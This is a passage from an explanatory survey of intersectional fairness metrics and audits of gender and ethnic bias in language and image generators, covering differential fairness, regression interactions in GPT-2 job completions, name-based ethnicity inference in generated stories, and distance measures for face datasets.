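| White women / White men / Black women / Black men | ε | Size-weighted deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 400 / 100 / 100 / 400 | 1.39 | 0.150 |
| 720 / 180 / 20 / 80 | 1.39 | 0.054 |
| 400 / 400 / 0 / 200 | infinite | 0.080 |
| 490 / 490 / 0 / 20 | infinite | 0.010 |
| 500 / 500 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 / 50 / 450 / 50 | 0 | 0 |

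In the set with 20 Black men and no Black women, Black figures are 2% of the output. The ratio of women's shares has a zero in the denominator, so ε is infinite. The weighted deviation is only 0.02 × 0.49, or about 0.01, because only about ten Black women are missing from the 1,000 images. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass this generator, even though all the Black figures in the set are men.

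A single figure can also change ε from infinite to finite. If one of the 20 figures were a woman, ε would fall to about 2.3, and one labeling error could make that difference. Foulds and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to every count, a simple Bayesian estimate that keeps ε finite, but the result then depends on the constant. For these 20 figures, ε is 2.4 with a constant of 1 and 4.6 with a constant of 0.1.

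ε also depends on which attribute is the outcome. With gender as the group and "depicted as Black" as the outcome, the set with 720 White women has an ε of 2.43 instead of 1.39, because 31% of its men but 3% of its women are Black. The weighted deviation stays at 0.054 because its formula is symmetric in the two attributes. A generator's published ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which attribute was the outcome.

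Both measures are 0 for the last two sets, even though one contains no Black figures and the other is 90% women. Neither definition uses an outside reference distribution. Like the measures of association in the first section, they have to be reported with the marginal shares.

### Three requirements for an intersectional metric

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, propose three desiderata for such metrics. One, "minimal justice", requires that the standard of fairness not be lower for some groups, especially disadvantaged ones. They argue that subgroup fairness may violate this, because it multiplies a group's deviation, which cannot exceed 1, by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier could treat a group that is less than 1% of the population in any way and still pass.

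"Consistent conceptualization" requires that a metric's underlying idea of fairness apply without exceptions. Differential fairness meets this requirement because it requires near-equality between all cells. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a probabilistic definition by Molina and Loiseau fails it because the definition permits severe discrimination as long as few people are likely to experience it.

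"Incentive compatibility" means that a metric should neither discourage data collection nor reward deliberate errors. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time overall but 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its deviation weighted by group size is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If researchers collect more data until the group makes up 20%, and both accuracy rates stay the same, the weighted deviation rises to 0.14. A company could therefore improve its score by leaving the group out of its data. Himmelreich and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about differential fairness, because the effect of more data depends on whether the estimated gap is larger than the true one.

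Both definitions require equal outcome rates here. Metrics with this requirement also fail the part about deliberate errors, because a classifier can equalize the rates through intentionally wrong predictions. That objection doesn't apply to neutral prompts, which have no correct gender.

These verdicts rest mostly on argument. The paper's experiments use 18 public datasets, but mainly to test two metrics that Himmelreich and colleagues propose themselves. For each group G with n people and an accuracy of m, they compute

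m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Their "optimist's" metric is the smallest upper limit across the groups, and their "pessimist's" metric is the smallest lower limit. They retrained models with 10% to 100% of the data from the group that determined the score, in steps of 10%. Both metrics tended to rise as the data increased, so neither discouraged data collection in these tests. But the interval has no width when m is 0 or 1, so for a group of 20 figures with no women, it would run from 0 to 0 and suggest complete certainty.

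They tested the size-weighted deviation separately, using only groups that made up at most 10% of a dataset, which excluded seven of the 18 datasets. They show results for four of the remaining 11 and describe the others as similar. When they added data from a small group alone, the deviation rose for every small group in two of the four datasets and, at least initially, for nearly every small group in the other two. When they added data from the whole population, the deviation stayed level or fell. They did not run a comparable test of differential fairness.

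Running a neutral prompt more often is like adding data from the whole population, so an auditor has little reason to avoid it. Developers face a worse incentive, because they can lower both measures by leaving a group out. In the table above, a generator's weighted deviation rises from 0.010 to 0.080 when it goes from 20 Black men to 200, still with no Black women. If it stops producing Black figures entirely, both measures fall to 0. Neither definition would penalize Gemini Flash 2.5 Image for producing no Black figures in Balestri's 1,600 images.

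### How defenders can respond

Kearns and colleagues have a statistical reason for weighting a group's deviation by its size, despite the charge that this neglects small groups. They want to protect a vast number of groups at once, and some tiny groups in such a collection will have extreme rates by chance. Without the weight, an auditor could not tell these from real violations. Foulds and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, the moral argument that reducing unfairness for a large group benefits more people. Neither argument addresses the neglect of a small group whose deviation is large and well measured. An auditor can avoid hiding such a group by reporting its size and deviation separately as well as their product.

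Differential fairness requires enough data for every cell. Foulds and colleagues argue that researchers can often obtain it because most applications involve only about 4 to 32 groups. This can be harder with neutral prompts. GPT Image 1.5 produced 38 Black figures in 1,600 images, and at that rate an auditor would need about 17,000 images to get 400. Identity prompts would supply the figures immediately, but they measure only what the generator does when the user names an ethnicity.

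Whoever chooses the groups also influences the result. Gohar and Cheng cite Youjin Kong's objection that definitions which limit the groups for computational convenience risk repeating the gerrymandering they are meant to prevent. They recommend involving a wider range of stakeholders in the design.

The choice of ethnicity labels has the same effect in an image audit. In BiasIG's "tennis player" example, women were 56.28% of the White players, 35.31% of the East Asian players and 21.88% of the South Asian players, so ε is ln(56.28/21.88), or 0.94. If the two Asian groups were equally large and an auditor merged them, women would be 29% of the combined group and ε would fall to 0.68. Merging groups can never raise ε, by the averaging argument above, so a generator may look fairer in one study than in another only because the first study used fewer ethnicity labels.

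## Jobs that GPT-2 gave to men and women of each ethnicity

Unlike a loan program, which has two possible outcomes, a language model can complete a sentence about someone's work with hundreds of jobs. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, fitted a separate regression for each common job and tested whether gender and ethnicity interact. They studied the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The model is long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but auditors still use the method.

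The prompts had the form "The [ethnicity] [man/woman] works as a ...", where the ethnicity was Asian, Black, Hispanic, White or left out. Kirk and colleagues collected 7,000 completions for each of these ten prompts. Further prompts with religions, sexualities, political affiliations and first names brought the total to 396,000 completions. A program extracted the job titles but found none in 10.6% of the sentences from prompts that named an identity.

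| Ethnicity in prompt | Most common jobs for women | Top five jobs, women | Most common jobs for men | Top five jobs, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | waitress 14%, nurse 11%, maid 6% | 41% | security guard 8%, manager 5%, waiter 4% | 24% |
| Asian | waitress 14%, maid 11%, nurse 8% | 42% | waiter 9%, security guard 7%, manager 4% | 27% |
| Black | waitress 18%, nurse 10%, maid 7% | 44% | security guard 8%, waiter 7%, bartender 5% | 29% |
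| Hispanic | waitress 16%, nurse 14%, receptionist 7% | 48% | security guard 9%, janitor 7%, waiter 7% | 33% |
| White | waitress 17%, nurse 11%, maid 7% | 44% | waiter 6%, security guard 6%, janitor 5% | 25% |

Each share is conditional on the gender and ethnicity given in the prompt. Women's jobs were more concentrated than men's in every row. "Prostitute" was the fourth most common job for Black women, at 5%, and was not among the top five for any other group in the table.

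### A regression with product terms

Logistic regression predicts the log odds of an outcome, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. For each job, the equation was

log odds(job) = β₀ + β₁ × Woman + Σ_c γ_c × Ethnicity_c + Σ_c δ_c × (Ethnicity_c × Woman)

"Woman" is 1 if the prompt names a woman and 0 if it names a man. "Ethnicity_c" is 1 if the prompt names ethnicity c. For "the man," every term except β₀ is zero. β₁ is the gender gap when the prompt names no ethnicity, and γ_c is the effect of adding ethnicity c to "the man."

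The product coefficient δ_c is the change in the gender gap when the prompt names ethnicity c:

δ_Black = [log odds(Black woman) − log odds(Black man)] − [log odds(woman) − log odds(man)]

Each δ compares the gender gap for one ethnicity with the gap for prompts that name no ethnicity, so the difference between the Black and White gender gaps is δ_Black − δ_White. The equation has ten coefficients for ten prompts, so it reproduces the ten observed shares exactly and adds no information beyond a table of those shares.

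A product coefficient can be zero even when a conditional share is high. Suppose GPT-2 completes the sentence with "nurse" for 1% of men and 5% of women with no stated ethnicity, and for 2% of Black men. The odds ratio between women and men with no stated ethnicity is 5.2. If the share for Black women is 9.6%, the odds ratio between Black women and Black men is also 5.2, so δ_Black is zero, even though Black women get the job almost twice as often as women with no stated ethnicity. If the share for Black women were 15%, their odds ratio to Black men would be 8.6 and δ_Black about 0.5.

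The coefficient can also be positive when the share is low. If the shares were 0.2% for Black men and 2% for Black women, δ_Black would be about 0.7, even though women with no stated ethnicity would get the job more than twice as often as Black women.

Whether the analysis finds an interaction also depends on the scale. In the example with 9.6%, the gender gap is 4 percentage points when no ethnicity is given and 7.6 points for Black people. An analysis of plain percentages, like the one of attractiveness scores in the first section, would therefore find an interaction of 3.6 points where the logistic regression finds none.

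*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests whether the effects of personal attributes interact or only add up. It uses 10,000 Indian personas that combine six attributes, including gender, caste and religion. A linear regression without product terms predicts how a language model would treat each subgroup if the effects added up, and the audit tests for departures from that prediction. A comparison with one attribute at a time could flag Muslim women even if the effects of "Muslim" and "woman" only add up. Distinguishing interactions from added effects helps to explain a disparity, but the people described face the same disparity either way.

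### Frequent significance, little added fit

Kirk and colleagues fitted the equation to 55 jobs. They counted a coefficient as significant if a value at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true value was zero. The gender term was significant for 71% of the jobs, or about 39. The product terms were significant for 38% with "Hispanic," 36% with "Black," 29% with "Asian" and 16% with "White." Some job titles, such as "waiter" and "waitress," already indicate gender and were analyzed separately, but a few such titles cannot account for all the significant gender terms.

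Chance does not explain most of the significant products either. The percentages imply that about 66 of 220 coefficients were significant, while chance alone would produce about 11 if no interactions existed. Kirk and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests, so any one of the 66 could be a false positive. The four products for a job also share two baseline prompts, "the man" and "the woman," so an unusual sample from either could distort all four.

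Sample size affects how often a result is significant. If a job accounts for 5% of the completions for each of the four prompts in a comparison, a 24% difference between two odds ratios is significant with 7,000 completions per prompt. For a job at 0.25%, about the rarest the analysis kept, one odds ratio would have to be roughly 2.6 times the other for the difference to be significant. The percentage of significant products depends on how common the jobs are and on how strongly gender and ethnicity interact.

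To measure how much the terms improved the predictions, Kirk and colleagues used McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L_model / ln L_null

L_model is the probability that the fitted equation assigns to the observed completions. L_null is the probability under an equation that ignores the prompt. Adding gender to the ethnicity terms raised pseudo-R² by an average of 3.22 percentage points, and adding their products raised it by another 0.40. In a sample of this size, even a gain below 0.05 points would be statistically significant for a job with a 5% share. Kirk and colleagues conclude that interactions matter but that gender has the stronger influence.

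The average gain of 0.40 points in pseudo-R² is compatible with large disparities for single groups, because pseudo-R² gives more weight to patterns that affect more of the completions, much as subgroup fairness gives more weight to larger groups. Suppose a job accounts for 5% of completions for nine of the ten prompts and 10% for "the Black woman." The interaction terms would then add only about 0.3 points. If all five prompts about women had a share of 10% instead, the gender term would add about 1.7 points. The coefficients for each job are needed to find disparities that affect a single group.

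### Labor data without the cells

Kirk and colleagues also compared GPT-2's output with the US workforce in 2019. They had used the same number of prompts for each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, so each made up 12.5% of the sample. To match the workforce, they multiplied the results for each combination c by

γ(c) = G(c) × E(c) / 0.125

where G is the gender's share of US workers and E is the ethnicity's. For Black women, this is 0.470 × 0.123 / 0.125, or about 0.46. The product G × E is the independence baseline, so the calculation assumes that women make up 47% of workers in every ethnic group. An intersectional audit is supposed to test that kind of assumption.

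They made this assumption because they found no labor statistics broken down by both gender and ethnicity. Like the table that Gupta and Brown used, *Employed persons by detailed occupation*, a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, does not combine the two. But the bureau's companion table, *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*, does so for the whole workforce and for broad groups of occupations. In its 2019 counts, women were 52.8% of Black workers, 47.4% of Asian workers, 46.0% of White workers and 43.2% of Hispanic workers. Black women were therefore 6.5% of the workforce instead of the assumed 5.8%.

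The differences are larger within occupation groups. In management, business and finance, women were about 56% of Black workers but 43% of White workers. The shares were similar in 2024, at about 55% and 44%, according to the newer edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*.

The reference shares for single jobs also assume that gender and ethnicity are unrelated. Women were 36.4% of lawyers and Black people were 5.9%, so the reference share for Black women is 2.1%. By the Fréchet bounds, the true share could be anything from 0% to 5.9%. If gender and ethnicity were in fact related among lawyers and GPT-2 had correctly reproduced that pattern, the comparison would have counted it as an error.

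Kirk and colleagues report that GPT-2's predictions were close to the US figures, especially for Asian and Black workers. They measured closeness by mean squared error, which tends to be low for small groups because the predicted and reference shares are both small. Their result for gender alone does not require the independence assumption. GPT-2 overestimated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where women were less than 25% of US workers, and underestimated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they were more than 75%.

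### The modal worker

Five years later, a much larger audit still lacked reference data for the cells. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. They requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, which they asked for 1,000. They report a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. Each profile stated the person's gender and ethnicity, so the audit did not need a classifier to infer them.

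The models usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender accounted for 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini. That gender was not always the majority in the real workforce. For example, women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women.

Compared with labor statistics, White workers were underrepresented by an average of 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. These differences add up to −11 instead of zero because the Bureau also counts many Hispanic workers as White, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of people more than one label. Part of the apparent shortage of White workers therefore comes from the overlap in the Bureau's categories.

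Van der Linden and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of regressions, but this does not fix a standard error that is too small. In GPT-4's regression for women, the intercept was −0.137 (p = 0.545) under the ordinary method and −0.132 (p ≈ 10⁻⁹⁹) under the robust method used for the main results. The robust standard error is about the size one would expect if all 410,000 profiles, rather than the 41 occupations, counted as independent observations.

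The study did not compare groups such as Black women with the workforce, because the labor tables it used have no figures for them. Associations between gender and ethnicity in the output can be measured without reference data, since every profile has both labels. But when nearly everyone in an occupation has the same gender, such an association may appear only across occupations. Suppose a model makes every housekeeper a Hispanic woman and every truck driver a White man. Each job has only one ethnic group, so gender can't be compared between groups within a job, but across the two jobs all the Hispanic workers are women and all the White workers are men.

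Other recent audits of generated jobs also study gender separately from ethnicity. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) used successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt did not state a gender, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage of further training and 3.14 times after the last. The paper's regressions include interactions between gender and training stage, but the worker profiles do not specify ethnicity.

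### Census data for the missing cells

The missing reference figures are available for many occupations. *2014–2018 Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation* (Montalvo and Beckhusen, 2023) describes Census Bureau tables that break down 236 occupations by sex and seven categories of race and ethnicity. The Bureau compiled them from the American Community Survey to help enforce employment discrimination law, and first released them in February 2021. In these tables, a worker who is both Hispanic and White counts only as Hispanic, which fits the single labels that language models usually assign.

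The tables have two main drawbacks for auditors. They merge 569 specific occupations into 236, so a job in a prompt may have no exact match. They also go out of date quickly because a new edition appears only about every ten years, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions on Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation*.

For newer years or finer occupations, auditors can use the survey's public microdata, which are anonymized records of individual respondents. A five-year file covers about 5% of the population, enough for many national estimates. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 97,000 chemists and materials scientists in 2019, 7% of them Black. A five-year file would include roughly 340 of these Black scientists. An estimate of the share of women among them would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more after accounting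 for the survey's design.

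## Names and pronouns in stories by five language models

Kirk and colleagues named the gender and ethnicity in each prompt, and Van der Linden and colleagues had models state both. An ordinary request for a story doesn't specify either or ask the model to, so an auditor has to infer them from the text. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Laissez-Faire Harms* for 500,000 stories by ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. These were leading models in late 2023, when the researchers collected the stories, but they are now long out of date.

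The 100 prompts are requests for stories of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work, or with partners, friends and siblings. None specifies a gender or ethnicity. Half are "power-neutral," such as one for a story about a student who excels in science. The other half add a second character who depends on the first, as when a star student mentors a struggling one or a doctor treats a patient. Shieh and colleagues call the first character dominant and the second subordinate. Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt.

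### From text to labels

A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 extracted each character's name and the words that refer to the character, such as "she," "Mr." or "husband." A program matched those words against three lists to label the character as a woman, a man or non-binary. It labeled characters with no such words as unspecified.

Shieh and colleagues checked the extraction against 4,600 hand-labeled stories. Of the gender references the model extracted, 98.0% were correct, and it found 97.0% of all the gender references in the stories. For names, the figures were 98.1% and 99.3%. Before fine-tuning, the model had missed almost a fifth of the gender references, partly because it had difficulty distinguishing singular "they" from plural "they".

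Ethnicity labels come from first names because 90.9% of the responses used only first names. The main source is a set of Florida voter records with the names and self-reported race of 27 million people. It has no separate categories for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, so Shieh and colleagues estimated the share of people with each name who belong to those groups from the countries of origin of people with Wikipedia biographies. Because the two sources are separate, a name's shares may not add up to 100%.

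### Fractional counting

The simplest way to use such data is to assign every name to its likeliest group. Shieh and colleagues instead used fractional counting, in which each character adds P(e | name) to the count for each ethnicity e. Among n characters, the estimated share is

P(e) = (1/n) × Σᵢ P(e | nameᵢ)

The two methods can give very different results, as in this example with invented percentages:

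| Name | Characters | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 600 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Marcus | 300 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Maria | 100 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| **Fractional count** | 1,000 | 650 | 185 | 165 |
| **Likeliest group** | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

Assigning each name to its most likely group eliminates the Black characters, because no name in the table belongs mostly to Black people. Fractional counting keeps them, but 60 of the 185 Black characters it counts come from the name Emily. A model that named every character Emily would still get a Black share of 10%, so fractional counting can hide the near-total absence of a group.

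This problem is worst for the smallest groups. The five models produced almost no names for which more than 10% of the people with that name are American Indian or Alaska Native, or more than 24% are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. The counts for these groups therefore consist almost entirely of small fractions of names that mostly belong to people from other groups.

Those fractions also distort the joint table. If a group makes up 1% of the people with every name, it is estimated to include 1% of all the women and 1% of all the men. The estimated share of women in the group then equals their share among all characters, whatever the model wrote. Gender and ethnicity look unrelated because the names carry no information about that group.

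### Weights that pool women and men

In the table above, suppose pronouns show that every Emily and Maria is a woman and every Marcus is a man. The fractional counts then give 65 Black women and 120 Black men, so women are 35% of the Black characters. In general, the estimated joint share is

P(g, e) = Σ P(g, name) × P(e | name)

where the sum runs over all names. The formula assumes that women and men with the same name have the same mix of ethnicities. That matters little for names that belong almost entirely to one gender, but it can distort the results for names that both use.

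Suppose the voter data contain 1,000 women and 3,000 men named Jordan, and that 50% of the women but only 10% of the men are Black. The pooled share is (500 + 300)/4,000, or 20%. If the stories contain 100 women and 100 men named Jordan, pooled weights give 20 Black women and 20 Black men, while separate weights for women and men would give 50 and 10. Pooling lowers women's share of the Black Jordans from 83% to 50%. It also lowers the total number of Black Jordans from 60 to 40, because women are a quarter of the Jordans in the voter data but half of those in the stories.

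### Representation and subordination ratios

Shieh and colleagues measured omission in the power-neutral stories with a representation ratio:

R_rep = p(group) / p*(group)

Here p is the group's share of the characters and p* is its share of a reference distribution, usually US Census figures. A ratio below 1 means the group is underrepresented.

For the stories with two unequal roles, they used a subordination ratio:

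R_sub = p(group | subordinate) / p(group | dominant)

This ratio is 1 if the group is equally common in both roles and 2 if it is twice as common in the subordinate one. It needs no outside reference, but it doesn't measure how often the group appears.

Fractional counting dilutes this ratio. Suppose, with the invented percentages above, that the dominant characters are 990 Emilys and 10 Marias, and the subordinate ones are 800 Emilys and 200 Marias. The Hispanic counts are then 106.5 and 230, which gives a ratio of 2.2, while the ratio for Maria alone is 20. To bring out such patterns, Shieh and colleagues also computed a median racialized subordination ratio. They kept only names whose share for a group exceeded a threshold, calculated the ratio separately for women and men, repeated this for thresholds from 1% to 100%, and took the median. In the example, Emily drops out at a threshold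 of 10%, so most thresholds give a ratio of 20, which is also the median.

### Results by gender and ethnicity

In the power-neutral stories, the estimated White share ranged from 71.0% to 84.1%, depending on the model and setting. Median representation ratios were 1.25 to 1.34 for the White group and 0.22 to 0.66 for the other ethnic groups. The ratio was 1.07 for women and 0.10 for non-binary characters. Nearly all the differences from the reference were significant at p < 0.001. These results treat ethnicity and gender separately.

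The interaction between gender and ethnicity is more visible in the characters' roles. White women were about four times as common among star students as among struggling ones, with a median R_sub of 0.25. At work, White men were the more dominant group, with a median of 0.69. The median racialized ratio showed subordination in 104 of 120 combinations of gender, ethnicity, model and setting for Asian, Black, Hispanic, and Middle Eastern or North African characters, compared with one of 30 for White characters.

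The counts for individual names in the school stories, pooled over all five models, show where such ratios come from:

| Name | Likeliest ethnicity | Dominant | Subordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White (83%) | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White (88%) | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | Hispanic (72%) | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Hispanic (87%) | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Amari | Black (86%) | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
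| Jamal | Black (73%) | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Priya | Asian (68%) | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Hiroshi | Asian (67%) | 0 | 36 | undefined |

Sarah and John have almost the same ratio, but Juan's is about five times Maria's. Assuming the stories are independent, the 95% interval for that factor is roughly 2.8 to 8.8. The models were more likely to cast characters with either Hispanic name as struggling students, and the skew was stronger for Juan.

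The Black and Asian names seem to show the same gender pattern, but PaLM 2 wrote every story that has Amari or Priya as a star student. The result for Black women at school therefore depends heavily on one model's repeated use of one name. A significance test that counts each of the 1,251 Amaris as a separate observation measures how reliably PaLM 2 repeats this choice, not how it treats Black women with other names. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that current frontier models also draw on a narrow set of names when a prompt gives them little direction.

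### Why some ratios exceed 1,000

Shieh and colleagues conclude that people from minority groups are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to encounter subordinate portrayals of their identities than representative or empowering ones. The largest ratio they highlight is 1,308.6, for Hispanic men in Claude 2.0's school stories. They also report 352.2 for Asian women in Claude's workplace stories and 350.7 for Middle Eastern or North African men in PaLM 2's.

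Such values depend on a few dominant characters. Across all three settings, Claude gave the name Juan to 1,380 subordinate characters and one dominant character. A second dominant Juan would have halved the ratio from 1,380 to 690. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/1,380 + 1/1), or 1.0, so the 95% interval runs from about 190 to 9,800. Even this interval is rough, because the normal approximation works poorly with a count of one.

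When a name never appears in one of the roles, Shieh and colleagues add a small constant to the counts, as Foulds and colleagues suggest for ε. For example, the stories include 134 struggling students named Ahmed and no star students with that name, so adding 1 to each count gives a ratio of 135. Ten times as many stories with the same pattern would give a ratio of 1,341, so in such cases the size of the ratio depends on how many stories the researchers generated.

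The difference in shares is easier to interpret than their ratio. In the 50,000 stories Claude wrote with a subordinate role, a character named Juan filled that role in 2.8% and the dominant role in 0.002%. The ratio is over 1,000, but the difference is 2.8 percentage points.

However, the skew does not depend on one rare event. Claude 2.0 gave seven Hispanic men's names that it often used, including Juan, Diego and Luis, to 3,222 subordinate characters and 12 dominant ones, a ratio of 269 (95% interval about 150 to 470). This is strong evidence that it rarely gave these names to dominant characters, but not that the true ratio is in the thousands.

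### How much a first name can show

A first name is weak evidence of a person's ethnicity, and a fictional character has no ethnicity beyond what the text conveys. Shieh and colleagues reply that they measure how the stories present characters rather than who the characters are. They cite experiments in which employers treated job applicants differently depending on their names, which shows that readers infer ethnicity from names. They also chose the Florida data because its ethnic composition is within 4.57 percentage points of the Census figures for every group. An alternative dataset of mortgage applications overrepresented White people by 23 points.

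The accuracy figures above 97% measure only the extraction of names and gender references from the text. They do not resolve the objection, because readers may not associate a name with the ethnicity that the voter data assign to it. This source of error differs from the mistakes of image classifiers, which can at least be compared with human labels for the same picture.

Some assignments look wrong. "Liz" is 79.9% Hispanic in the data, although "Elizabeth" is 75.5% White. "Akira," a Japanese name, is 61.5% Black. People who register to vote under a nickname or an uncommon name may differ from the characters a reader would imagine.

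But such errors can also hide subordination. In Llama 2's stories, Maria was a subordinate character 5,663 times and a dominant one 324 times, a ratio of 17.5. Adding Liz, who was subordinate 7 times and dominant 161 times, reduces the ratio to 11.7. Fractional counting has a similar effect because it adds a fraction of the characters with common names to every group.

The high ratios therefore apply to characters with distinctive names, not to whole ethnic groups. Black Americans whose names are also common among White people contribute little to the ratios. For Hispanic, Asian and Middle Eastern characters, the names may also signal that a character is an immigrant. In one of Claude's stories, Maria has just moved from Mexico and needs an American student's help in Spanish class.

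In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same stories without using names. They searched for words that state a character's national origin. Among characters with a stated origin outside the United States, 8,919 were subordinate and 145 were dominant, a ratio of 61.5. This supports the finding of Shieh and colleagues without relying on voter data, but it does not cover Black characters with no stated foreign origin or separate women from men.

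Both analyses share a weakness in the prompts. The prompts for stories with unequal roles call the dominant character "American" but give the subordinate character no nationality, so a model might make the second character foreign for contrast. Nguyen and colleagues tested a related explanation by asking GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, for 292,500 stories in which the dominant character came from one of 195 countries. A subordinate character had a stated foreign nationality in 21 of the 1,500 stories for the United States (1.4%), compared with about 0.05% of those for other countries. Naming a country was therefore not enough by itself to produce the pattern. But they did not make the subordinate character American and leave the dominant character's nationality unspecified, which would have separated the effect of the role from that of the label.

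Nguyen and colleagues also compare the 1.4% with 1.8% in the older stories and conclude that the change of model made little difference. But the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 stories, and only half of those have a subordinate role. Among those 250,000, the rate was 3.6%, more than twice GPT-4.1 Nano's rate. The new prompts also replaced "American" with "from the United States," so the change of model may not account for the whole drop.

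### Occupational stories with stated ethnicity

An auditor can avoid inferring ethnicity from names by asking the model to state it. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for 24 stories at a time about workers in each of 25 occupational groups, and told the models to give every worker a gender and an ethnicity. The researchers still had to use judgment in classifying the labels. They grouped nationalities into African, European, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian or Pacific Islander, counted Middle Eastern workers as Asian, and treated Americans with no further description as White.

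With this basic prompt, women made up 51.5% of the workers for all three models. The researchers then tried two ways of balancing the output. For the baseline, they used a prompt that specified equal proportions of ethnicities and genders. For their own method, they first asked the model to explain its skewed results, then included the explanation in a new prompt.

They divided the observed share of each combination of gender and ethnicity by an equal share of 12.5%, so a ratio of 1 is on target:

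| Model | Range with baseline prompt | Range with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.85 to 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 to 2.0 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

The average move toward the target was statistically significant for all three models, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.031. But the explanations may not have caused it, because the final prompt also included a request for a balance of "genders within each ethnicity," which the baseline prompt did not. A fair test of the explanations would include that phrase in both prompts.

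Because these ratios use joint shares, they also reflect how common each ethnicity is. If 40% of workers were Asian and half of those were women, Asian women and Asian men would each have a ratio of 20/12.5, or 1.6, even though there was no gender gap.

### Newer models

More recent audits cover current models but do not repeat the comparison of dominant and subordinate characters by gender and ethnicity. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) collected 51,840 outputs from six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They counted only identities stated in the text and did not let their labeling system infer anything from names.

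That rule avoids the errors of name data but leaves much less to measure. When the prompt did not request demographic details, gender was the only attribute comparable across all six models. Studying ethnicity required telling the models to state it. In a randomized check, this instruction changed the mix of characters by an amount that depended on the model and the attribute. Names are therefore hard to replace in an audit of ordinary stories.

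Depending on the model, women made up 77% to 100% of the US chief executives in the stories. With only 30 characters per model, the 95% interval for the lowest figure runs from about 59% to 88%. A share of 77% gives a representation ratio of 1.5 relative to the US population but 2.3 relative to actual chief executives, 33% of whom are women. Zheng and colleagues argue that auditors must justify their choice of reference as well as measure the distance from it, but they report only marginal shares.

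Results from English-language prompts may not carry over to other languages either. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) audited more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. They found that harmful stereotypes usually differed by language or were common to a cultural region, and that the groups most affected changed with the language of the prompt.

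## Gender, ethnicity and age in faces from eight image generators

Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with eight openly available models released between 2023 and 2025, and labeled each face by gender, ethnicity and age. The Western models are FLUX-schnell, Proteus, SANA and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3), and the Chinese models are Hunyuan, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1.

The plain prompt was "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing." Six other prompts described the person as happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful. None of the seven prompts specified a gender or an ethnicity. Each model produced 1,000 faces per prompt, and the FairFace attribute classifier labeled them. The joint table has 24 cells, which combine two genders, four ethnicity labels (White, Black, Asian and a merged group called "Others") and three age groups (young, under 40; middle-aged,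 40 to 59; and old, 60 and over).

### The distance between two joint tables

Wei and colleagues use three measures of how far apart two sets of shares, P and Q, are. On a joint table, each sum runs over all the cells d:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(d) − Q(d)|

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(d) × log [P(d) / Q(d)]

JS = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The total variation distance (TVD) is the measure from the first section, except that it compares P with any table Q instead of a table of equal cells. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each cell's share in P to its share in Q, weighting each cell by its share in P, so swapping P and Q changes the result. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both tables with their average, M. It is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical tables to 1 for tables with no occupied cells in common.

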